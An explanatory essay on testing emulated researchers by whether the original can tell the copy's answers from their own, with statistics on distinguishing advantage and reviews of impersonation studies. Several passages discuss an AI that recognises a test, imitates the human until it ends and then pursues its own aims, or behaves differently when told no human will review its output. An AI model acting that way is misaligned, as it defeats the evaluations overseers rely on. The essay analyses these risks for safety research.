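# What Indistinguishability to the Original Does and Does Not Certify About an Emulated Researcher

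## Emulated researchers and the test in which the original is the judge

An emulated researcher is an AI system built to do research as one particular living person would. Given a question or a table of results, it should respond roughly as that person would, including any doubts about the method and suggestions for what to try next. The person is the original, and the system is the emulation, or copy. The idea has supporters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, because many in that field would like more work from a few people whose judgement they trust.

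One way to test whether an emulated researcher works is to mix its answers with those of the original researcher and ask the original to tell them apart. If the original does no better than chance, the emulation passes, but deciding what to trust it with afterwards is harder.

### Simulating a brain and predicting a text

Ideally, an emulation would be a working model of the original's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. It calls a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Its example is a large language model trained on a person's diary, which picks up the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the author's style and opinions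 convincingly. But if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

Nobody can build the ideal version yet. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. People had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. No team has recorded the activity of nearly all the neurons in a brain at once, even in a worm.

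In practice, people therefore build simulations in the strict sense. They take a large language model and either fine-tune it (train it further) on the person's writings or put the writings into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The builders usually still call the results emulations, replicas or digital twins. That looser usage suits the test, since the judge sees only the answers and not how they were produced.

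The two kinds of system would still handle the same request differently. Suppose someone wants the essay that a researcher will write after five more years of thought. A simulated brain could in principle live through those five years and then write the essay. A language model would predict the essay from texts it has already processed. The less the request resembles anything the person has written, the more the model has to rely on other material, such as what similar people tend to write or a guess at what the world will look like by then.

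### Replicas that people have built

One of the better documented attempts is a replica of Alexey Turchin, who writes on life extension and digital immortality. Turchin and Sitelew (2024) describe in *Sideloading* how they made it from a very long prompt. One file contained the most important facts about Turchin, in some 300,000 tokens (a token is a few characters of text), and a second, mostly diaries, contained another 800,000. Turchin then questioned the replica, adding facts where it got his life wrong and rules or samples of his writing where it got his manner wrong. After about a month, he estimated that it answered 70% of factual questions about him correctly and caught his style and personality, which he calls "vibe", about 20% of the time. His estimate for brilliant insights was near zero. These figures are Turchin's own impressions of his replica, and the models date from 2024.

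Better models have not necessarily been better copies. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the essayist Gwern Branwen complains that chatbots imitate Branwen badly, and says that GPT-3 seemed to have a better grasp of "Gwern" in 2020 than the far more capable GPT-5.5 Pro has in 2026. Branwen argues that the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant also gives it a fixed personality. Branwen proposes fine-tuning a model of under 100 billion parameters on about a gigabyte of Branwen's own text, including more than a million chat messages, and continuing to train it as Branwen corrects it. Branwen was exploring a prototype in the summer of 2026. An encouraging result would be for the model to turn a one-sentence topic into an essay that Branwen could publish unedited.

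Controlled studies of people who are not researchers point to a similar gap. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people and had language models predict their answers in situations that the interviews had not covered, on subjects such as universal healthcare and public surveillance. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched people's answers 68.61% of the time, according to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese report on the work. The same people, asked again two weeks later, matched their own earlier answers 85.66% of the time. The model is now more than a year old, and opinions on policy are not research, so the figures are weak evidence of how close a copy of a scientist could come today. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on another study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were based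 on.

### Why alignment researchers want copies

The case for copying researchers starts from a shortage of labour. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), argues that working out how to build superintelligent AI safely may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and that humans are slow and scarce. Hundreds of copies of one researcher could work at once. *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2025), a forum post about one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, proposes teams of hundreds of virtual alignment researchers, with a digital Yudkowsky running millions of tests against each new model. One reader replied that when language models play Yudkowsky and comment on drafts, their answers lack the extreme and unique insight that he often supplies.

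The AI may not need to be a copy of anybody, since general-purpose research agents already do some of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set such agents to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Experienced people had offered ideas for seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, although the people had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

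Those faults have benchmarks, though, so a score can settle which method is better. Much of alignment research has no such benchmarks. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, holds that AI is rapidly taking over technical execution and that the scarce input is now the judgement needed to turn a vague worry into a precise question and to decide which lines of research matter. On such questions, people rely on their trust in particular researchers. Carlsmith points out that part of this trust rests on evidence about how the work was produced, for instance that a colleague is mostly trying to do good research. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. Copying a trusted researcher seems to avoid the problem, on the argument that a perfect copy is as safe to rely on as the original. The remaining task would be to show that the copy is good enough.

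### The test in its simplest form

To run the test, an organiser other than the original collects questions from the original's field. The original answers some of them and the emulation answers the rest. The organiser removes anything that would reveal the source, such as file names or formatting, and shuffles the answers. The original then reads one answer at a time and labels it "mine" or "not mine". With equal numbers from each source, guessing would get 50% of the labels right on average, and the emulation passes if the original does no better than that.

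The discussion from here on uses an invented example. The original labels 400 single answers, 200 of their own and 200 from the emulation, and gets 200 labels right, which is the expected score for random guessing. The original also flags any serious faults while reading, and flags none in the emulation's answers.

Turchin and Sitelew describe an informal version of this test, in which Turchin read the replica's answers and judged each as "me or not me". He found that the ability to do this fatigues quickly, and he warns that the person may start to pick up habits from the chatbot, which would make the two more alike without improving the replica. He did not include the original's own answers among those he judged. People do not repeat themselves exactly, as the two-week figure of about 86% suggests, and an original may well disown something they did write. Nobody can tell how often that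 happens unless the test includes genuine answers. The original may remember writing those answers, but a gap of some weeks between writing and judging reduces that risk.

Another way to check a copy of a researcher is to use the published record. *MirrorMind* (2025), which models individual scientists, sampled 200 authors from a public database and asked the AI agents modelling them sixteen questions about each author. In one task, the agent saw an author's recent papers and had to pick the author's next paper from ten candidates. This kind of test needs no cooperation from the scientists, but it can cover only published work.

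People other than the original can also act as judges, as experts and ordinary readers did in an experiment with a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Sometimes friends are the only people left to ask. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes a replica that an acquaintance built from a 4,000-page archive of a Russian researcher who died in 2022. Kiriluk's closest friend found that it conveyed his style, slang and interests with high accuracy. The builder also reports that it often forgets things, keeps returning to an unfinished dissertation and has to be corrected by hand every day. The friend can vouch for the replica's tone of voice, but only Kiriluk could have said whether he would have put his name to the articles it has since written.

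The main reason for choosing the original as judge is that they have evidence no one else has about how they would answer a question, often one that nobody has asked them before. They know their unpublished views and the arguments they tried and dropped, and they have a sense of which phrasings they would avoid. Outsiders may know the published work well and still miss these things. Turchin could find only two friends to whom he could show samples. Branwen goes further and calls the original "the one judge whose opinion counts", arguing that nobody else can see whether an answer is what the original would have said. A practical advantage is that when the original is a respected researcher, the judge is also an expert in the field who reads every answer closely in order to label it.

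### Fidelity, correctness and trustworthiness

People who hear that an emulation has passed may take the result to show fidelity, correctness or trustworthiness. Fidelity is how closely the emulation's answers match those the original would have given. Correctness is whether an answer is true, or a method sound, regardless of who produced it. Trustworthiness is whether people can reasonably rely on the emulation's work without checking it, given what depends on that work.

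Suppose the original is a good experimenter except for a habit of ignoring how many comparisons lie behind a striking result. A colleague has tried 20 ways of making a language model more honest, and one of them beats the untreated model at the usual 5% level of significance. Asked whether that method works, the original would say yes. The emulation also says yes, in the same manner and for the same reasons, so its fidelity is high. But the reasoning is unsound. If none of the 20 methods had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would reach significance by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An emulation that suggested running the experiment again first would have given a better answer, even though it would have been less faithful to the original.

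Whether the colleague can trust the emulation's "yes" depends on what the answer will be used to decide. If it only decides which method to rerun tomorrow, the colleague can accept it unchecked, because the rerun will probably expose a fluke. If it decides whether the method goes straight into a product that millions of people use, the colleague should check it, and skipping the check would be a mistake even if the method later turned out to work.

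Builders of replicas run into these differences too. Turchin and Sitelew observe that measuring whether an insight is new and good does not show whether it is "my" insight. They also count it as a failure when the replica displays knowledge that Turchin lacks, which makes the replica less faithful but may not make its answer worse. *Guardian Angels* separates fidelity from quality less sharply. Branwen writes that if a copy captures a person's values, preferences and personality, the person can trust it as much as they trust themselves. Elsewhere Branwen describes the reaction that a good copy should draw from its original: "that is what I would have said—but better." An original who reacted that way to an answer in the test would have to decide whether to label it "mine".

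## What a complete match with the original would establish

An emulation that improves on its original is, strictly speaking, an inaccurate copy. To see what fidelity offers by itself, suppose the match is complete, meaning that in every situation the emulation gives each possible response with the same probability as the original would. The definition uses probabilities because people do not always answer the same way. Several writers have argued that people could rely heavily on such a copy even if nobody understood how it worked inside.

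### No worse than the original

If a laboratory sends the emulation a question it would ordinarily send to the original, and the match is complete, then good, mistaken and harmful answers are all as likely as before. What the laboratory does next depends on the answer, so the later consequences are equally likely too. The emulation may have serious faults, but the laboratory already accepted them when it relied on the person.

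The laboratory might even be better off with the copy, because a copy can work faster than a person. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a forum dialogue about copying human brains into computers, presents running alignment researchers faster as a third option, besides slowing AI down and making the researchers more productive. Its organiser suggests that a copy of a human could plausibly come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

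This argument supports expecting the copy to do about as well as the original, but little more. If the original would never have solved a problem, the copy probably won't either. The argument also assumes that the researcher keeps working in ordinary surroundings, whereas a text predictor asked for the original's future work must also predict the future world. If it assigns a high probability to a hostile AI writing under the names of human researchers by 2050, its most accurate prediction of a paper from that year is a text by that AI. The laboratory would then be worse off than if it had asked the original today.

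### Replacing people one at a time

A forum post, *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, extends the argument from one researcher to the whole world. In an ordinary Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to say which is which. The post assumes that machines could pass a much harder version, so that for any person, some machine produces outputs that no detector can tell from that person's. The detector can be any combination of people and computers that uses up to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. It compares many copies of the person with many copies of the machine, each living through about a year from some ordinary starting state, such as sleepy, surprised or slightly drunk.

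The post's author then defines an AI as aligned if it gives the world the same probabilities of various outcomes as continued human government would. The proof that such an AI is possible goes as follows:

1. Replace one person, say the president of the United States, with the matching machine.
2. Suppose that this made a detectable difference to how the world turns out. Anyone could then look at how the world turned out and work out whether the president was a person or a machine.
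3. The rest of the world would therefore be a successful detector, and the assumption was that no detector succeeds. So the replacement makes no detectable difference.
4. Replace the next person and apply the same reasoning, and continue until machines hold every position of influence. AI now runs the world, and the world turns out as it would have under people.

The replacements serve only to show that an aligned AI could exist, so nobody would have to carry them out. In a more ambitious version, the author takes any goal, imagines the best possible team of up to ten billion humans for achieving it with the Earth's resources, and replaces the members of that team instead. The author argues that, in either version, anyone who thinks aligned AI is impossible must also think that no machine could ever pass the strong test.

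The proof is less rigorous than it looks, because a difference that nobody can detect may still exist, and small differences add up. If each replacement raised the probability of a world war by one in ten billion, no one would notice any single replacement, but eight billion of them could raise it by as much as 0.8. The limit on computation is also a problem. By a common rough estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight billion people would use about 2.5 × 10³² operations in a year. That exceeds the limit, so the rest of the world could not count as a detector. The version of *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* on another forum has a limit of 10³⁵, which is high enough.

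These problems matter less when there is only one researcher to replace, and the central idea is useful there. If anything would go differently because the emulation did the work, that difference could be used to tell the emulation from the original. For example, if other teams failed to replicate the emulation's findings more often than the original's, the replication rate would be a detector, even if the original could not tell the two sets of answers apart by reading them. A complete match means that no detector can tell the two apart, including detectors that take years to give a result. The invented test uses only one detector, the original, on 400 answers.

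### Imitation as a training target

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitation learner would probably not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. An imitation learner is a system that learns from records of human behaviour to predict what a person would do next, and then does that. No human has ever had total control of humanity, and very few who gained it would accept extinction. A system that did these things would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, while an advanced imitation learner should be a good one.

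They contrast this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results and so pushes it to be as competent as possible. They consider long-term planning systems trained this way a serious danger. An imitator is instead trained to be as human-like as possible, so a better imitator should be less likely to cause the catastrophe.

Most of the paper answers six arguments that imitators would be dangerous anyway. One of them, from David Krueger, is that "do this in the best possible way" may be a simpler idea for a system to learn than "do this as a human would". A system that learned the simpler idea might seize control of the world to make sure it finished its task. Cohen and Hutter reply that the system has to account for all of its training data, and that nobody in the data has ever planned like that, not even people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper.

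Another argument, from Branwen, is that an imitator of human text might conclude that it is in a story about a superintelligent AI and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that it would still be imitating a human author. Human authors do not know how to take over the world, so they cannot write a plan that would work outside the story.

This argument is fairly persuasive about extinction, because the behaviour it rules out is so unlike anything people have done. It is much less reassuring about careless safety evaluations or overstated results, which people produce regularly and a good imitator would produce too. It also applies only to systems trained purely to imitate, and many replicas run on commercial chatbots, whose developers have usually added reinforcement learning to make them better assistants.

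### Exact and inexact copies

Yudkowsky (2018), who is usually pessimistic about proposals for aligning AI, accepts that an exact imitation of a human would have exactly the same alignment properties as the human. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* responds to a plan by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to build a powerful AI out of many systems that imitate people. Yudkowsky considers Christiano reasonably aligned, and would be more or less content to see him given "the keys to the universe", expecting him to hand them back later. He does not say the same of an AI that learns to maximise a person's approval, since it might win that approval by means the person would never have used.

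Yudkowsky then asks how quickly the guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact, and his answer depends on the kind of inexactness. If the only difference is that the copy is five IQ points less intelligent than Christiano, and people know this for certain, he thinks most of the guarantee would survive. If the copy's outputs are merely close to Christiano's on some numerical scale, he expects the guarantee to disappear quickly when a clever adversary chooses the small differences. In a long computer program, for instance, changing a single character can switch off a safety check. He least likes the case in which people know only what a pass shows, that a human cannot tell the copy from the original, because this rules out no harm that a human would fail to detect.

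Christiano replied that he did not expect perfect imitation either. He hoped to train imperfect imitators whose mistakes would make them less capable but not dangerous, and to use other methods to check for harmful behaviour.

Yudkowsky also argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It should be easier to build a program that beats Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century master of the board game Go, than one that plays so much like him that a scholar could not tell the difference. A human is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that could imitate a researcher exactly would therefore probably be more capable than the researcher. Before anyone could benefit from the copy, they would need a reason to believe that the machine was only imitating.

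### A property and a test

Each of these arguments depends on how the copy would behave in circumstances nobody has observed. The replacement argument requires the match to hold whatever happens next, and the baseline argument requires it to hold for the new problems the laboratory wants solved. Cohen and Hutter's argument requires the imitation to remain accurate if an opportunity to seize control ever arises. Yudkowsky's concession is explicitly about an exact copy.

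A finite test cannot establish a complete match. Suppose one emulation is a perfect copy of the original, and another is identical except that it recommends whatever is quickest when told that its answer will go into effect without human review. If none of the test questions mentions review, both emulations give their 200 answers with the same probabilities, and the original is no more likely to catch one than the other. Adding another thousand questions would not help unless some of them mentioned review.

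In the comments on *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a critic called jimrandomh pointed out that an AI smarter than a human could work out that it was in a test, behave like the human until the test ended, and then pursue its own aims. The post's author replied that such an AI would have failed the test, because it would not have behaved like the human in all circumstances.

The critic answered with an analogy. A bank gives job applicants a "trustworthy bank teller test". One applicant passes, gets the job, steals everything within reach and flees. It would be odd for the bank to conclude that the applicant had failed the test, since a test happens before it matters. The critic then supposed that the bank had advertised the job both at a community college and on a private forum for brilliant con artists. The test would now be nearly worthless, because the con artists would imitate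 the students until it was too late. The bank would do better to avoid attracting con artists.

The author insisted that passing was a purely mathematical criterion, which an AI either meets or does not. The author compared it to the centre of mass, a concept people can use without first explaining how to measure it for a particular pile of materials.

The theorem can be about a property that nobody knows how to measure, but it still cannot help someone who has a test result and must make a decision. An engineer can weigh the parts of a building, calculate its centre of mass and say how large the error might be, because the laws of mechanics connect the measurements to the answer. Nothing similar connects 400 answers to what an emulation will do in a situation unlike any of the questions. Here, "a pass" always means the test result, and "a complete match" means the property that people would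 like to infer from it.

The connection might come from knowing how developers built the system, as the second half of the bank analogy suggests. For example, the author suggested that developers could look for the smallest model that mimics the person, since a model with no spare capacity would have no room for exotic extra behaviour. This might work if developers could find such a model and show that it was the smallest. But the evidence would then come from how they made the model, and they would need it in addition to the pass.

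### The original in the copy's circumstances

If the match really were complete, the emulation would be as trustworthy as the original would be in the emulation's position. That position may be very different from the one in which the original earned people's trust. Colleagues trust a researcher because of how that person has behaved at a normal pace, among other people, with limited power and a night's sleep between decisions.

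A perfect copy of a researcher would inherit any weakness the original has in unfamiliar situations, and would probably meet such situations much more often. A machine-learning system can work well on inputs like its training data and fail badly on unfamiliar ones, and people may have the same weakness. Their values and judgement developed in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range they may give nearly random answers or fall for an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Wei Dai has been writing about this problem since at least December 2018, according to *Human-AI Safety*, an index of forum posts. Dai's 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still includes it, as a group of risks that arise from the interaction between human nature and AI design.

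Speed is one reason an emulation might diverge from the original. If a simulated brain ran a hundred times faster than a biological one, it would experience a century in each calendar year. A colleague who took a day to answer a message would seem to take more than three months, so the copy would in effect be working alone. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* could easily imagine finding their own future self horrifying after hundreds of years of changing values. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which considers whether emulations would serve the people they came from, notes that an emulation would drift away from the original over time and would have to keep studying her to know what she wanted.

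One remedy is to restart the copy from the same state every morning and give it written notes on its earlier work. A replica made from a language model already works much like this, since it normally begins each conversation afresh. Restarting limits the drift, but the notes can still carry a bad idea from one day to the next.

Restarting also makes the copy easier to manipulate. Suppose the original would wrongly approve a dangerous plan for one in a thousand ways of presenting it. The original would soon become suspicious of someone who tried several versions. But each freshly restarted copy would be hearing about the plan for the first time, so someone could try 5,000 versions without raising suspicion. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, even though every copy would have answered exactly as the original would.

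Using many copies creates a different problem. Christiano described an arrangement in which each copy works for a single day and passes messages to others, and none sees the whole project. Yudkowsky objects that the good character of the members may not carry over to the group. If kind and honest people each carry out one small step of a calculation that none of them understands, they cannot tell whether the result will be used for good or evil. Perfectly faithful copies would not solve this problem, because real people in the same arrangement would have it too.

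An emulation might also have far more power than its original ever had, for instance if a company let it approve the release of new AI systems. Few researchers have shown how they would behave in such a position. Some people would be bad choices however faithful the copy. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus says that malevolence and ideological fanaticism might survive even a long period of idealised reflection. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* is more hopeful about certain people. It suggests that some emulations, though not all, would be sentimental enough about their originals to serve them in the vast majority of circumstances.

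People still disagree about how serious this is. In discussions of Dai's posts, other researchers pointed out that people have some protection because they can notice that a situation is strange and stop to reason about it. Explicit reasoning has worked well in many environments that human ancestors never encountered. But cults and conspiracy theories show that people can reason their way into terrible conclusions, especially when somebody is trying to lead them there.

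The people running an emulation control many of its circumstances and can make them better than the original's. An emulated researcher could always be well rested, have pleasant company and face no deadline. The people running it could keep its working day short, limit how often anyone may repeat a request, and give it no authority to act. Under those conditions, a perfect copy might be safer to rely on than the original researcher.

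The 400 answers in the invented test contain no evidence about the harsher conditions. The original wrote their 200 at an ordinary pace, during an ordinary working life, and judged the emulation's answers by imagining what they would have written in that life. The original could not judge an answer a copy gave after thirty years of solitary work in this way, because they do not know what they would think by then.

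## Turning the test score into a bound on difference

An organiser can turn a judge's score into a statement about how much the emulation differs from the original, at least on questions like those in the test. The conversion uses distinguishing advantage, which measures how well a particular judge tells the two apart, and total variation distance, which measures how different the two are.

### Advantage and distance

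A judge's distinguishing advantage is their accuracy minus the 50% that guessing would give. A judge who labels 58% of the answers correctly has an advantage of 0.08.

Total variation distance, or d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event. Suppose a colleague asks whether a result is ready to publish. The original answers "yes" 50% of the time, "run it again" 30% and "no" 20%. The emulation gives those answers 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. To calculate d, add up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halve the total:

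d = ½ (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.3|) = 0.1

If d is 0, the two sources behave identically. If it is 1, they never give the same answer.

The accuracy of the best possible judge follows from d. Any rule for labelling single answers amounts to choosing a set of answers, A, to label "mine". Let P(A) be the probability that an answer from the original falls in that set, and Q(A) the probability for the emulation. Half the answers come from each source, so:

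accuracy = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A))

The judge is most accurate when A contains every answer that the original is more likely to give than the emulation. P(A) − Q(A) then reaches its maximum, d, and the accuracy is ½ + d/2. In the publishing example, the best judge labels "yes" as "mine" and "no" as "not mine", and is right 55% of the time however they label "run it again". The formula is standard, and *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes* (2012), a physics paper, gives it for a black box that draws one sample from either of two distributions.

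*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) lists an equivalent definition of d. It is how often the two sources' answers still disagree when they are paired to agree as often as their probabilities allow. An emulation with a d of 0.1 is like a system that gives the original's answer nine times out of ten and a different answer otherwise.

When a test contains many questions, d is an average over them. An average of 0.1 could mean that the emulation differs slightly from the original on every question, or that it matches perfectly on nine questions out of ten and gives answers the original would never give on the tenth.

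### What 200 right out of 400 allows

In the invented test, the original labels 200 of 400 answers correctly. The 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 45% to 55%, so an original whose true accuracy is 55% could have scored 200 by bad luck. If the original were the best possible judge, an accuracy of 55% would mean ½ + d/2 = 0.55, so d = 0.10. Even on that generous assumption, as many as one answer in ten might differ from what the original would have given.

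A shorter test allows a much larger d. If the original gets 20 out of 40 right, the interval is about 34% to 66%, and d could be as high as 0.32. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many answers. The original would have to judge nearly 10,000 answers and still score 50% to bring the limit on d down to 0.02. Turchin found that judging answers from his replica tired him quickly, so few originals are likely to judge that many.

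The lower end of the interval also matters, because a judge who is right only 45% of the time over a long test has detected a real difference but swapped the labels. This can happen when an emulation is more convincing than its original. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) reports a similar effect, with participants rating imitated answers as more authentic than the answers the speakers had actually given in a debate.

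Different patterns of answers can also produce an accuracy of 50%. An original who labelled all 400 answers "mine" would get 200 right, and so would one who labelled none of them "mine". The organiser should therefore report how often the original accepted their own answers and how often they accepted the emulation's. The advantage is half the difference between those two rates.

Reports of impersonation tests sometimes give the rate at which judges accept the imitation but not the rate at which they accept the real person. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), people chatted with imitations of individuals and took the best fine-tuned models for the real person in 44.44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best prompt-only model. Whether 44% is close to a pass depends on how often the same judges would accept the real person. Their advantage over guessing would be about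 0.03 if they accepted the real person half the time, and about 0.23 if they did so 90% of the time.

An organiser who cannot get more answers can give the judge more information by showing both answers to a question side by side. *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (2025) treats this as a separate test that is harder for the two sources to pass. In the publishing example, side-by-side comparison would raise the best judge's accuracy from 55% to 56.5%. It seems to help real judges too. The participants who preferred imitated politicians did so by about two-thirds of a standard deviation when they rated single answers, but by only about a fifth when they compared the two directly.

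### Small differences over many answers

People will rarely want just one answer from an emulation. If d is 0.02 for each answer, and a project needs 50 independent answers, then under the closest possible pairing of the two sources, each pair of answers agrees with probability 0.98. All 50 pairs agree with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the distance between the two complete sets of answers can be as large as 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. The best possible judge would be right 51% of the time on single answers, and could be right as much as 82% of the time on complete sets.

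Whether the distance grows that much depends on the kind of difference. If the emulation invents a reference in 2% of its answers and the original never does, the distance over 50 answers reaches the full 0.64, because 64% of its 50-answer sets will contain an invented reference. If the original answers "yes" to 50% of a series of yes-or-no questions and the emulation to 52%, each answer again has a d of 0.02, but the distance over 50 answers is only about 0.11, because the small excess of yeses is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

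Even with a perfect judge, the invented test allows a d of 0.10 per answer. Over ten answers, d could grow to 0.65, and over 50 to more than 0.99. An emulation could therefore pass the test on 400 single answers and still do something the original would never have done in almost every 50-step project.

These figures assume that each answer doesn't depend on earlier ones. In a real project, each step builds on earlier ones, so one unusual choice can lead the emulation into a situation the original would have avoided. A d measured on ordinary questions might not apply there.

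### One judge, another judge and every judge

The limits on d so far have assumed that the original is the best possible judge. Without that assumption, a score of 50% places no upper limit on d. A judge's advantage is at most d/2, so a high score sets a lower limit on d. A low score may mean that d is small or that the judge missed the difference.

Suppose the emulation's answers all have an even number of words, while only half of the original's do. A program that labels odd-length answers "mine" and even-length answers "not mine" would be right 75% of the time, so d is at least 0.5. The original doesn't count words and could easily score only 50%. An even word count is harmless, but d would be just as large if the emulation always left out a safety check that the original includes half the time. The next section discusses why an original may overlook such a fault.

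Cryptographers distinguish these ideas. *Oblivious-Transfer Amplification* defines the advantage of a single distinguisher and the advantage of a class, which is the advantage of its best member. It measures advantage as the difference between the two acceptance rates, which is double the figure used here. The statistical distance between two sources is the advantage of the class of all distinguishers, including those that would take far too long to run. The original researcher is one distinguisher, and a panel of colleagues with good software would be a somewhat larger class.

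Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, apply the same distinctions to imitation games. In their basic test, the imitated agent is the judge. Agent B talks to either another B or an agent A that imitates B, and A passes if B identifies which one it is talking to with probability at most ½ + ε, for some small ε. This is the closest counterpart to a test in which the original judges the emulation. In a second version, any third agent can be the judge. Their most demanding definition, statistical imitation, requires A's outputs to stay within a small total variation distance of B's after any conversation history. That would satisfy every judge, but they write that "there is no good way to test it", since there are infinitely many possible conversations.

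They then ran the basic test on nine language models, in 2,160 games. Each judge had to work out whether it was talking to its own kind of model. Accuracy varied widely among the judges, with Gemini 3.1 Pro averaging 81% and GPT-5.4 only 55%. GPT-5.4 did badly because it rejected almost every model it talked to. It recognised another copy of itself in just 7 of 39 games, and it rejected Gemini's imitation in 36 of 38. Giving the two kinds of game equal weight, its accuracy against Gemini was about 56%, so Gemini's imitation came close to passing even though GPT-5.4 almost always rejected it.

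Claude Opus 4.6 was a more discerning judge. It recognised itself in 39 of 40 games and caught Gemini's imitation in 22 of 40, so its overall accuracy against Gemini was about 76%. However, it accepted GPT-5.4's imitation in all 40 games.

Mitropolsky and colleagues repeated some of these games after telling the judge, Opus, to ignore style and claims about identity and to ask at least one question of substance. Opus still recognised itself every time, but it caught Gemini's imitation in only 1 of 25 games, and its accuracy fell to 52%. Gemini's instructions had not changed, but Opus was asking different questions, so the two results are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that Opus had relied mainly on style. When the researchers also told Opus to ask the hardest questions whose answers it could check, it caught 5 of 25.

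In a smaller experiment with third agents as judges, DeepSeek V3.2 accepted Opus's imitations of other models 96% of the time, while Gemini accepted them 3% of the time. An imitator's success rate therefore means little unless the judge is named. Acceptance rates alone do not show which judge was more accurate.

Longer conversations helped the good judges. With one question, Opus was right about Gemini's imitation 40% of the time, and with three or more it was right 90% of the time. Ministral 8B, a much weaker model, was still fooled by Gemini no matter how many questions it could ask. The targeted experiments used few games, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is what we would expect if small differences add up and only some judges can use them.

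### Imitations of named people

The same dependence on the judge appears in tests with people. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, trained and prompted a small language model with ten years of a volunteer's private messages. They mixed the volunteer's real replies to 60 prompts with simulated ones and asked judges to rank the replies by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years put the real replies first most often. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, significantly preferred one of the simulations to the real replies. The real and simulated replies differed by the same amount for both groups.

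Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built an imitation of the paper's lead author from about 434,000 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends each chatted for up to ten minutes with both him and the system, without knowing that one of the two was an AI, and then tried to pick out the real man. They were right in 13 of 20 rounds. The 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 43% to 82%, so the result is compatible both with guessing and with friends usually being able to tell the two apart. Wellyanto and colleagues claim neither. The system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

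In an earlier round of the study, without AI, people tried to tell a friend from a second friend who was imitating the first, and were right in only 17 of 30 games. Those who caught the AI often noticed that it overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, and it said "let's gooooo" early in a conversation when he would have saved it for the end.

An older experiment is closer to the case of an emulated researcher. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to identify his answer among the five. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The researchers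 had expected at least 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog did almost as well as the experts, at 48%, while members of the public were close to chance.

This result also gives a lower limit on d. If a fifth machine answer had replaced Dennett's, the experts would have picked it only 20% of the time. Changing the source of one answer cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than d. So d was at least about 0.51 − 0.20, or 0.31, although ten questions are too few for a precise figure. Some of the difference was superficial. For example, Dennett called two fellow philosophers "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used their surnames.

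On two questions, more experts chose a machine answer than chose Dennett's. One asked whether anyone could ever build a robot with beliefs. Dennett answered that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on beliefs. Five of the 25 experts chose that answer. Eleven chose a machine answer that some robots already had beliefs, and eight chose another machine answer.

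In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the experts had good reasons for their choice. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was well known for the view that a chess computer has beliefs if people can predict its moves by treating it as though it does. He became much more sceptical about AI late in his career, but his later writings were a small part of his work. The experts and the model had both learned from the whole body of work, and they agreed with it more closely than the living Dennett did. Schwitzgebel describes a replica as a snapshot, or an average, of what a person has produced over time.

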